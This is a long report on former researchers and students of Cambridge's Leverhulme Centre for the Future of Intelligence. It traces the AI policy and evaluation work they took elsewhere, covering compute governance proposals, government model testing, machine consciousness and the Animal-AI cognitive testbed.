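# Alumni of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in AI policy and safety

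## What is the centre, how does it train people, and who counts as an alumnus?

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the nature, ethics and effects of artificial intelligence. It opened in October 2016 with a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. Philosophers, computer scientists, literary scholars and designers have worked there, many of them on short contracts. The centre has also taught master's students since 2021. Some former staff and students have gone on to work on AI policy and safety in think tanks, AI companies, government testing bodies and other universities.

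### Founding and structure

CFI grew out of an older Cambridge centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's future such as climate change, disease, war and new technology. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped develop the proposal for CFI there. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015), he explained that the new centre would stand alone but collaborate closely with CSER. It would keep the long-term safety of AI at its core, but its scope would extend beyond CSER's questions about catastrophe and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to include nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons.

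The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price became director, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as deputy. Three other universities joined as "spokes", led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Oxford took part through the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

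Careers were part of the plan from the beginning. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities. He thought one of the most important things the centre could do was help make a young area of research one where talented people could expect to spend their whole careers. He hoped for this across the field, and nobody promised that the lasting jobs would be at CFI.

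In November 2023 the university put CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which builds AI systems as well as studying them, under a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* (2023) presents the merger as a way to get historians and philosophers working with computer scientists and roboticists. CFI still listed Oxford as a partner in a February 2023 job advertisement, but by November 2025 it named only Imperial and Berkeley as spokes.

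### Learning on the job

For most of CFI's history, people usually joined through a fixed-term research post attached to a project. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, counted ten projects in the early years, most spanning more than one institution. Each had an academic leader, and most employed one or more postdoctoral researchers. Some were technical, such as those on how to align AI reliably with human values or make a system's decisions understandable to people. Others were in the humanities and social sciences, including projects on democracy and on AI narratives, the fictional and non-fictional stories through which people understand intelligent machines. Price called the projects the "root structure" of a new community, since they both did research and drew in people from fields that had not thought much about AI.

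Many of these projects were short. CFI's *Completed Projects* gives March 2020 as the end date for three of the founding project leaders, David Runciman, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John. Postdocs stayed for similarly short periods. Karina Vold, a philosopher, was a research fellow from 2017 to 2020, and another fellow on CFI's lists stayed from June 2019 to April 2021. Contracts of two or three years are normal in British universities. A centre that uses them will have a steady stream of leavers however well it trains people, which matters when interpreting their later careers.

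The posts closest to AI policy and safety were in AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme that CFI and CSER run together. Its researchers study how AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, look for interventions that would help across many possible futures, and work with governments, companies and civil society to get recommendations adopted. This last task is unusual for a postdoctoral job, which normally involves only publishing research, and it is the most likely place for a philosopher or psychologist to have picked up the habits of a policy adviser.

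Jess Whittlestone was a senior research fellow in the programme from 2018 to 2021, and Haydn Belfield was a research fellow. Both brought work from the programme into AI policy. CFI's *AI: Futures and responsibility* lists them with José Hernández-Orallo and John Burden, who study how to measure what AI systems can do. The programme overlaps with CFI's humanities work. Belfield and Kerry McInerney chaired a project on the global politics of AI that belonged to both AI:FAR and the programme on narratives and justice.

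If the posts trained people, they did so through the work and the duties attached to it, not through a training scheme with a syllabus. For example, CFI's 2022 advertisement, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, was for someone to study ethical AI in practice and also coordinate the centre's research programmes.

More recently, CFI has begun to offer the lasting careers that Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind. In December 2024 the university advertised a permanent post at the centre, an *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI* (2024), starting in September 2025. The Institute's staff list of May 2026 includes several assistant and associate professors at CFI. People with permanent posts have less reason to leave, so fewer may leave in the centre's second decade than in its first.

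### The master's courses

CFI's courses are formal training, with lectures, essays and marks. CFI launched the first, the MSt (Master of Studies) in AI Ethics and Society, as a two-year part-time degree for people already in work, with a first intake in October 2021. The University of Cambridge billed it as the UK's first master's degree in the responsible use of AI. Stephen Cave, then CFI's executive director, wanted it to prepare future leaders for risks "much more immediate than a robot revolt", such as software that discriminates between job applicants.

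Students take four modules. The first covers the history and technical basis of AI, including how intelligence is measured in humans, animals and machines. The second covers ethical problems such as privacy, fairness and safety, and how the near-term challenges of AI relate to the long-term ones. In the third, students compare national policies, codes of practice and methods for assessing a system's impact. The fourth teaches research methods, from philosophical ethics to foresight, the structured study of possible futures. A 15,000-word dissertation counts for half the marks. Most in-person teaching takes place during four week-long visits to Cambridge. For the September 2027 intake, the University of Cambridge plans a cohort of about 65 and reports roughly four applications for each place, according to its *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*.

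A cohort of that size is more than six times the number of postdoctoral posts in the original plan, so students may well outnumber researchers among those who have passed through CFI. But most MSt students have careers before they arrive. Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI in 2023, described senior people from most of the major technology companies sitting alongside lawyers, journalists and staff from city councils and the National Health Service. An engineer who takes the degree and returns to the same job may do it differently, but has not moved from CFI into AI policy in any useful sense.

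The MPhil (Master of Philosophy) in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms is a nine-month full-time course. Ganesh (2022), who taught on the MSt, circulated a notice of the "new MPhil" in December 2022, and the first students began in October 2023. CFI's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms (ADA)* lists 27 of them, including a Brazilian technology journalist, an Australian political strategist, and recent graduates in law, philosophy and computer science. Their stated interests ranged from liability for self-driving cars to machine consciousness, and a fair number were interested in AI governance.

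CFI distinguishes the two degrees mainly by what students plan to do next. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the MSt is for professionals who want to understand AI ethics while they keep working, and the MPhil is more for people who hope to take a doctorate or to research and teach the subject. MPhil students take one core module, attend at least four electives, and write two essays and a dissertation of up to 12,000 words. No essay is tied to a module, so students can spend most of the year on AI safety or hardly study it.

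The course has become more focused on policy since it began. Joseph Fennell, one of the first students, wrote for the University of Cambridge in April 2024 that it had been a strong foundation for work in governance, evaluation or auditing but had taught little about law and regulation. Fennell thought this understandable, since governments were still writing the rules. By autumn 2026 CFI's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* offered topics including the EU AI Act, international agreements, the geopolitics of computing power, and capability evaluation (testing what an AI system can do, as distinct from what its makers built it to do). CFI now suggests "AI Safety & Governance" as one of three sample paths through the degree, and promotes the course as preparation for work in government and AI companies as well as for a doctorate.

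In 2023 CFI created the post of associate director for education to oversee all this teaching, and the philosopher Henry Shevlin later took it up. The University of Cambridge opened applications for a new PhD in AI and Society in September 2026. The first students are due to start in October 2027, so the programme has no graduates yet.

### Where people went

In its one general claim about what became of its staff, CFI reports on its vacancies page that they have gone on to "secure tenure and other positions" at institutions including the universities of Toronto, Glasgow and Oxford and the London School of Economics. It gives no names, numbers or dates. The vacancy beneath the claim closed in February 2023, so the claim is probably at least that old. All four destinations named are universities, so the claim is no evidence about moves to think tanks, AI companies or government.

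For the students, the only evidence is testimonials. Jai Patel, from the first MPhil cohort, got a full-time job at the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the British government body that tests advanced AI models. That move would support calling CFI a training ground, but Patel credits the network that came with the course and "the signal of the masters programme", which are contacts and a credential rather than training. Patel also praises CFI for teaching students to connect topics that specialists keep apart, which sounds more like training. Mathilda Mulert, a student in 2024–25, reports deciding during the course to pursue a PhD. Both accounts appear on pages meant to attract applicants, which are unlikely to feature disappointed graduates.

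Neither CFI nor the university appears to have published anything fuller, such as a list of former staff with their employers or figures on what graduates do. Anyone who wants this information has to trace people one at a time, through their own web pages and those of their employers. This makes people with public careers, such as think-tank directors, easier to find than a former research assistant who works in a ministry and may have no public profile.

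### Who counts

Even with a list of names, it would not be obvious whom to count. The first difficulty is that CFI overlaps with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Whittlestone is listed on CFI's pages as a former senior research fellow and in a January 2025 list of CSER alumni as a former senior research associate. Both centres can fairly claim Whittlestone as an alumnus, so adding the two lists together would count the same person twice.

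Many people also keep a formal tie to CFI after they leave. CFI gives the title of associate fellow to people who have such a tie but usually work elsewhere. Vold became one after 2020. CSER has a similar title, research affiliate, and 20 of the 29 people on its alumni list hold it. But an associate fellow of CFI has not necessarily worked there before. Of the dozens of associate fellows on CFI's list of November 2025, only four have an earlier research job at the centre noted beside the title. Some of the others may have had one too, but many are outside collaborators.

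This report counts as alumni people who held a research post or a student place at CFI and later took a main job elsewhere, whether or not they kept a tie. That includes Vold and Whittlestone, though CSER shares any credit for Whittlestone. It excludes associate fellows who never worked or studied at the centre and people who worked only at CSER. People who moved to one of the spokes are included because their employer changed. Kanta Dihal, for example, worked on AI narratives at CFI before leaving Cambridge for Imperial. CSER counts Ó hÉigeartaigh as an alumnus, but he is not a CFI alumnus because CFI's November 2025 list still included him as director of AI:FAR.

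People also move in the other direction. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's staff list of May 2026, *People*, lists Rachel Adams as CFI's executive director. Adams came to the role as founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, a research organisation that works on fair and inclusive uses of AI, according to the Institute's *Dr Rachel Adams*. The appointment was only partly external, because Adams was already a senior research fellow at CFI by May 2025, according to *Rachel Adams Bio* (2025), a profile from the United Nations Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). The Institute's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* advertised the job only to people with an existing role in the university. The post was one year's cover from January 2026, at three days a week, while Cave helped to run the Institute.

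Adams also kept the other job. The Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Rachel Adams*, a speaker's profile for an Oxford conference, lists both posts as current. This means Adams has moved closer to the centre and is not an alumnus under the rule. Adams may also have brought as much expertise to CFI as the centre had to teach.

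## What did Jess Whittlestone and Haydn Belfield take into AI policy?

Jess Whittlestone and Haydn Belfield both knew something about government before they worked on AI at Cambridge. Whittlestone, who has a doctorate in behavioural science, had advised government departments on their use of data and evidence at the Behavioural Insights Team, according to her Leverhulme CFI profile. Belfield had been senior parliamentary researcher to a Labour member of the shadow cabinet, according to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield*. At Cambridge, largely through AI:FAR, they developed a set of arguments about how governments should deal with AI, but CFI can't take much credit for teaching either of them how British politics works.

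### Principles that conflict

By 2019 companies, governments and campaign groups had published dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI. Nearly everyone agreed that AI should serve the common good and should not harm people. That year Whittlestone, Nyrup and two of their CFI colleagues argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that this agreement was less useful than it looked. Drawing on the experience of bioethics, they pointed out that principles are often too broad to guide anyone in practice. People who sign the same list can still disagree about actual cases, because the principles conflict when applied. They wanted the field to study these conflicts openly and work out how to resolve them case by case.

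One such tension is between making predictions more accurate and treating people equally. Suppose a hospital can buy software that detects skin cancer better than its doctors do on average, but worse than they do on dark skin. The principle of benefiting patients is a reason to buy it, and the principle of fairness is a reason not to. The hospital can't work out from either principle how many extra missed cancers in one group it should accept in return for fewer overall. Once it states the conflict this way, it can see other options, such as using the software only on patients for whom it works well, or asking the developer to train it on more images of dark skin. But that training would need more people's medical records, so the hospital would then have to weigh fairness against privacy.

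CFI made the same case to a policy audience in a longer report with the Nuffield Foundation, a British research funder, which announced it under the title *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'*. The report separates true dilemmas, in which every choice gives up something valuable, from conflicts that exist only because of current technology or budgets. The skin cancer case is mostly the second kind, and better data could remove much of the conflict. A government that mistakes it for a true dilemma will struggle over the choice when it could have funded better data instead.

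Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) accepts that principles make a poor starting point for detailed rules, but defends them mainly for their value in shaping the culture of the groups that build AI. That is compatible with most of what Whittlestone and colleagues wrote. A harder problem for them is that naming a tension does not determine who should resolve it. The hospital, the regulator and the patients might each resolve it differently, and a minister would want to know which of them should decide.

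### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Whittlestone also took on a division within AI ethics itself. Researchers had sorted themselves into a "near-term" camp, concerned with matters such as biased software, and a "long-term" camp, concerned with much more advanced AI. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Whittlestone and the philosopher Carina Prunkl argued that these labels merge four separate questions:

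- Does the work concern today's AI systems or much more capable ones?
- Does it concern effects on society now or effects far in the future?
- Are those effects fairly certain or speculative?
- Does the work cover harms of every size or give priority to extreme ones?

The answers may not all fit the same label. Someone who studies whether recommendation algorithms could weaken democracy over several decades is studying existing technology, but the effects are distant, uncertain and possibly extreme, so calling the work either "near-term" or "long-term" would mislead.

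I think this argument is more useful for policy than the other, because it shows where people with different worries could support the same measure. But a government with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to spend on speculative disasters, and Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that researchers' priorities do differ.

### Measuring progress

In August 2021 Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that AI changes faster than governments can make rules, and that governments learn about it largely from the companies they might need to regulate. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Officials could then spot a harmful product or a sudden jump in ability without waiting for a scandal or a company announcement.

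Officials also need to know what to measure. Whittlestone had worked on this in a paper on "artificial canaries", which Leverhulme CFI describes as a method for finding early warning signs of transformative progress in AI. Experts name milestones and map which ones would make others easier to reach. A milestone that would make many others easier to reach is a good one to watch. The method depends on the experts' map being roughly right, which is hard to achieve in a field that keeps surprising them.

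### From Cambridge to CLTR

Whittlestone joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank on extreme risks, as head of AI policy in March 2022. She was one of its first two hires beyond the founding team. When it announced the appointment, CLTR praised her experience of "working with governments to translate academic insights into policy recommendations" and noted that she had advised two government bodies, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Office for AI. Employers usually praise new hires, but the announcement suggests that CLTR valued the policy duties of her Cambridge job as well as her publications.

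Whittlestone had already worked with the think tank's founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther. The three wrote *Future Proof* (2021) with Belfield and seven others, according to CSER's *Angus Mercer*. The report set out how the UK should prepare for extreme risks, including AI and engineered pandemics. It recommended a government chief risk officer, better tracking of AI progress, more technical experts in government, and a commitment to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

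At CLTR, Whittlestone co-wrote evidence for a House of Commons committee's inquiry into AI governance. According to CLTR's summary, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, the submission recommended a wider set of expert bodies to support regulators and find gaps between them. It also urged the UK to work with other countries on shared risks and to consider regulation that cuts across sectors and anticipates harm. The interest in foresight and government expertise carried over much more clearly than the tensions argument, which is hard to find in these recommendations.

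Two 2023 papers, both featured on Whittlestone's profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), made the proposals more specific. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* recommends testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and separately whether it tends to use its capabilities harmfully. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes safety standards for the most capable models, a requirement that developers report to government, and powers to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Whittlestone was one of many authors on each paper, and some of her co-authors worked for AI companies.

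By November 2026 Whittlestone appears to have stepped back from running CLTR's AI work. GovAI, where she is an affiliate but not an employee, lists her on its *Team* page as a senior adviser on AI policy at CLTR and Hamish Hobbs as CLTR's director of AI policy. GovAI's separate profile of her still gives her old title, but the team page is probably right because it also lists Hobbs as director.

### What the UK adopted

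The UK has gone furthest with government testing. When it opened what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, it acquired much of the technical capacity that Whittlestone and Clark had called for two years earlier. They also wanted governments to track the everyday effects of AI across society, but the institute has concentrated on severe risks from advanced models. It is unclear how much the proposal influenced ministers, since by 2023 many people were urging them to test these models. One personal link is Jade Leung, who also co-wrote *Future Proof* and is, according to GovAI, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

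The UK also took up the call for international work, hosting the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and joining a network of national testing institutes. It has promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, a weaker commitment than keeping AI out of their control systems altogether. The government's 2022 resilience framework created a head of resilience, a post somewhat like the chief risk officer proposed in *Future Proof*.

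Binding rules have proved much harder to get. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. No licensing scheme seems to have followed.

### Belfield and verifiable claims

A scholar listing gives Belfield's employer as Google DeepMind, but no first-hand source confirms this. His Oxford profile lists him as a research associate at CSER since January 2017 and an associate fellow at CFI, while the University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield* describes him as a research fellow at CFI. If he has not moved to DeepMind, he is not clearly an alumnus of CFI. In either case, the evidence that CSER employed him is stronger than the evidence that CFI did.

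His work is easier to follow. He was a lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which has 59 authors in the list that CSER gives. The report starts from the problem that AI companies make promises about safety, fairness and privacy that outsiders cannot check. It proposes ways to turn such promises into claims that someone can verify:

- **Institutional mechanisms** give people reasons and opportunities to find problems. Examples include outside audits, "red teams" that attack a system to expose its weaknesses, and payments to people who report flaws.
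- **Software mechanisms** make the system itself easier to inspect, for instance through records of how developers built it and tools for understanding its decisions.
- **Hardware mechanisms** include secure chips and precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses. The report also recommends funding computing power for academics, so that people outside companies can test the companies' claims.

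Belfield's later work builds mostly on the hardware part.

### Why govern chips?

Compute governance means steering AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Belfield was the third of 19 authors of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gives four reasons why this might work. Large data centres are detectable because they take up space and use a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can refuse to sell them to someone, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone. Chips are also quantifiable, so a regulator can count them and estimate how much training they allow. Finally, very few firms make them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods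 he uses for comparison has between six and 59 manufacturers.

Belfield has also argued that governments should use compute to build AI. In a 2023 report for Labour for the Long Term, a campaign group, he proposed that Labour commit £11 billion to public cloud computing and a British large language model, "BritGPT". In office, Labour has adopted part of the idea but has not built a BritGPT. It shelved a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh in 2024, revived it in 2025, and promised a twentyfold expansion of public AI computing by 2030.

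### Four institutions

The 2024 paper, which Belfield posted online in July 2025, gives his fullest account of what he thinks governments could do with chips. He describes four institutions, three of them modelled on examples from nuclear policy or defence. His Oxford doctoral research is on why some arms control agreements succeed and others fail, so the approach may draw as much on his work at Oxford as on his work at Cambridge.

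**Domestic regulation** would apply to training runs above a threshold of about 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. Companies would have to notify the government before such a run and eventually submit a risk assessment. They would also have to protect the model from theft, let auditors check what large data centres were being used for, and pass independent tests before release. Most of these rules would not apply to smaller projects. Belfield admits that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those only after training, whereas a government can know beforehand how much computation a run will use.

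An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits. Belfield would eventually like inspections of data centres, but expects agreement on them to take a long time. The nuclear agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree its model for inspections.

**A Secure Chips Agreement** would help the agency enforce its standards. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that broke them, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports. Chips become outdated quickly, so a country could not rely on stockpiles. Members could track chips through a registry and check their location by sending each one a coded challenge and timing the reply. A chip smuggled abroad would take longer to respond.

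**A partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies** would train the most advanced models. Belfield compares it with the programme that built the F-35 fighter, and ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility.

These rankings are judgements, and the ones on peacefulness and avoiding rivalry are hard to accept. China would be outside the partnership, and probably outside the agency too. Its government might feel more threatened by an alliance that controls both the best models and the best chips than by a purely American project. Belfield acknowledges the tension with China, but argues that US export controls already cut China off and that his agreement would offer it a way back in.

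### Does progress still depend on compute?

Belfield says his proposals for all four institutions assume that increases in computing power will continue to drive much of AI progress. He concedes that they would be "much less motivating" if, for example, better algorithms greatly reduced the need for computing power.

There is now good evidence that this has begun to happen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He also writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Belfield put GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, and thought a run 10,000 times larger was possible by 2030. Steady growth at that rate would have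 reached roughly 10^27 operations by 2026, at least ten times more than most of that year's Claude models used.

This is most damaging to the compute threshold, because a rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would have missed most of these models. Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few frontier systems. Judging by Kaplan's figures, they may need to lower it instead. The EU already uses a threshold of 10^25 for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. Each reduction would bring in more companies and more harmless systems, which would weaken Belfield's argument that compute rules burden very few companies.

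It also exposes a flaw in the nuclear analogy, because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sharply every year, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb does not. backslashN, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, described Kaplan's figures as "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). If a dangerous model needs less compute, more groups can train one in unmonitored data centres.

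The case against Belfield is not conclusive. As Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN, a claim about "most" Claude models doesn't rule out that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. An agreement would also have to reflect how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which nobody outside the companies knows with much confidence. Kaplan's figures weaken the case for Belfield's threshold more than the case for his chip controls. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and companies need it for experiments and for serving users as well as for the final training run, so refusing to sell them chips would still slow them down.

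Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, another measure that companies could use to set limits. It tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. But it doesn't capture what the model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning, and a government cannot observe it from outside as it can a data centre. Officials would have to trust the company's figure or, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, be able to measure the model themselves.

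## Who went to AI companies, testing bodies and funders, and what did they take with them?

Henry Shevlin, who oversees CFI's teaching, joined Google DeepMind in May 2026 as a "Philosopher". According to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, he works there on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). He kept his Cambridge post part-time. On his website's *About me* page, as it stood in October 2026, he describes keeping "one foot in Cambridge". DeepMind therefore looks like his main job, so he narrowly counts as an alumnus.

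Shevlin was already studying consciousness when he came to CFI in 2017. He wrote his doctorate at the City University of New York under Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher known for his work on octopuses, and he dates his interest in animal and machine minds to about 2014. But the selected papers on his CV include none on AI before 2019. CFI probably gave him the time and colleagues to pursue an interest in machines that he already had.

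### Shevlin's arguments

In a 2021 paper, *Non-human Consciousness and the Specificity Problem*, Shevlin examined how strictly to apply theories of consciousness to animals and machines when the evidence for those theories comes mostly from people. One leading theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. If "broadcast" means the exact arrangement in human brains, neither an octopus nor a chatbot can be conscious. If it means any sharing of information between parts, a phone might be. The human evidence fits both readings, so it can't show which one to apply to anything else. Shevlin called this the specificity problem, and he proposes relying less on the theories and more on evidence about what a creature can do.

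That works better for animals than for chatbots. Unlike animals, language models learn from billions of sentences written by conscious people, so a humanlike answer from a model is much weaker evidence of a humanlike mind.

In another 2021 paper, Shevlin asked how we could know that a robot was a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. He proposed treating a machine as one to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with animals we already treat that way. Applying this proposal requires a way to find out which mechanisms a machine has.

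Shevlin also wants researchers to be careful with psychological terms, as he and Marta Halina, another CFI philosopher, argued in *Apply Rich Psychological Terms in AI with Care* (2019). Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to understand that others have beliefs and wishes. A program that predicts where another program will move next may have very little of that ability, and a researcher who uses the phrase for it encourages readers to assume it has the full ability. Shevlin has since encountered the problem himself. About a month before news of his appointment, Varsity reports, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet emailed him and described his work as addressing "questions I actually face". A model could write that because it does face such questions, or only because its training data included plenty of philosophy and science fiction.

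The risks of companion chatbots don't depend on whether the machine is conscious. Shevlin uses the term "Social AI" for systems that people turn to for friendship, romance or entertainment, and he surveyed their dangers in *All Too Human?* (2024). A lonely user can come to depend on a chatbot, and the company that owns it can then change its personality, raise the price or shut it down. He has also popularised the word "anthropomimesis" for a developer's decision to build humanlike features, such as a warm voice, into a machine. Anthropomorphism, by contrast, is a user's tendency to see human qualities in it. The distinction is useful for policy because a government can restrict the features that encourage people to grow fond of a chatbot, even though it can't stop them from doing so.

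It is too early to tell whether working for Google has changed what Shevlin argues. His CV lists four papers for 2026, including *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality* and *The Anthropomimetic Turn in Contemporary AI*, but gives no months, so they may all predate the job. His forthcoming works are a reply to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that computers can be conscious, an academic book on Social AI due in December 2026, and a popular book on machine consciousness due in 2027.

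### Testing for an ability, not a trick

From April 2023 to June 2026 Shevlin directed CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme, which compares human, animal and artificial minds. Its best-known project, Animal-AI, began before he took over. The project grew from a complaint that developers usually trained an AI system on one set of problems and then tested it on very similar ones. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) showed that such tests can overstate a system's abilities. They trained an agent, a program that acts in a simulated world, on simple two-by-two mazes. It solved 99% of mazes of that kind, but only 55% of irregular mazes and 41% of circular ones.

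Psychologists who study animals have long faced the same difficulty. A century ago, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by the people asking the questions. A good animal experiment therefore requires only the skill under study and basic skills that the animal is known to have, and it removes any cue that would let the animal succeed without the skill under study. The CFI team rebuilt such experiments in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, movable boxes and coloured balls that stand for food.

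One task puts food behind a barrier. The agent sees the arena through a single camera and can only turn and move forwards or backwards. An agent that has learned to turn until the food is straight ahead and then advance succeeds every time in an empty arena, but here it runs into the barrier and stays there until time runs out. To pass, it has to move away from the food first and go round. Easier tests check whether the agent can recognise food and steer towards it, so if it fails this task, the detour is more likely to be the reason. The experimenters also vary the layout, because an agent could otherwise pass by always turning left.

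The team turned the tests into a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, in 2019. McGill, Beyret and Halina explained in *Challenge Accepted* (2019) that entrants would not know the exact tasks in advance, just as animals don't. According to *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020), sixty teams spent four months training agents in any arenas they liked. When they submitted an agent, they learned only how many tests it had passed. The competition had 300 tasks, each in three versions. For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple program that only steered towards food and away from penalties.

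| Type of task | Simple program | Best entry | Average entry* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two visible paths | 72.5% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Detours | 0% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Food affected by gravity | 40.7% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| Tracking food that goes out of sight | 0% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| Using objects as tools | 0.8% | 9.5% | 3.4% |

*Among entries that beat the simple program overall.

The simple program failed every detour test, so heading straight for food is not enough to pass those tests. But it passed nearly three-quarters of the two-path tests, so a high score on them is weak evidence of anything cleverer.

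Low scores can mislead too. On the gravity tasks the average entry did worse than the simple program, but the organisers found that many agents did not recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained with food on the ground. These agents may have failed for a reason unrelated to gravity. Keeping the tests secret didn't rule out every shortcut either. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, gave his agent a small reward for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps. This helped on some tests, but an agent can seek out ramps without understanding what they are for.

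Beyret and colleagues had put human performance at close to 100%. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues checked this by giving 40 of the tasks to 52 children aged six to ten. The children clearly beat 30 of the competition's agents on detours and on tracking hidden food but, like the agents, did poorly at using tools. The simulated tool tasks may be harder than the real ones that crows and apes solve, so the agents' poor scores on them are weak evidence of how AI compares with animals.

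Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) later gave language models the same tests. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, three leading models of the time steered the agent by writing short commands, and children outperformed them too. Those models are now more than two years old, so the result doesn't show what current ones can do.

### Where the method went

Matthew McGill, who published much of this work as Matthew Crosby, was a research fellow in the programme, based at Imperial College London. In November 2025 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence listed McGill as a senior research scientist at DeepMind, working on building intelligent agents. The move was a short one, because McGill had worked in the lab of Murray Shanahan, who has a post at DeepMind as well as a chair at Imperial, according to the University of Cambridge's page on the programme.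 McGill went from testing agents to building them, but McGill and colleagues had already wanted Animal-AI to be a research path towards more general intelligence as well as a measure of it. A test that shows what AI can't do also gives developers a target, so this work may have done as much to advance AI as to make it safer.

Ryan Burnell provides the clearest case of a CFI idea reaching a company. *Ryan Burnell CV* lists a research post at CFI from 2021 to 2023, followed by Google DeepMind. At CFI, Burnell and Voudouris co-wrote, with others, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), which addresses the problem of agents that fail for the wrong reason. The method starts from what each task demands, such as seeing distant food or getting round an obstacle, and infers which mix of strengths and weaknesses best explains an agent's passes and failures.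 If an agent fails whenever the food is far away, however easy the route, the likely problem is its vision. The team called the result a "cognitive profile" and estimated one for each of 68 competition entries.

Three years later, Burnell was the first author of DeepMind's proposal for tracking progress towards AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. It proposes testing an AI system on each, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and reporting what share of those people the system beats. Burnell and colleagues call this a cognitive profile too. A system might beat 99% of people at reasoning but only 30% at attention, a weakness that an average would hide. They also want secret test questions,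 tasks that isolate one faculty, and several formats for each, all of which Animal-AI had or aimed for.

The paper can't be credited to CFI alone, because it has 13 authors and Burnell was active in a society for memory research before he joined the centre. DeepMind also dropped the Animal-AI team's interest in how an agent reached the food, and its framework deliberately covers only what a system can do. The framework counts a system's built-in tools as part of its intelligence, which the paper compares to calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

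So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper profiles only imaginary systems, and DeepMind still needed tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for designing tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps, including learning and attention. The framework also doesn't cover what a system tends to do with its abilities, which *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* had recommended that developers test separately.

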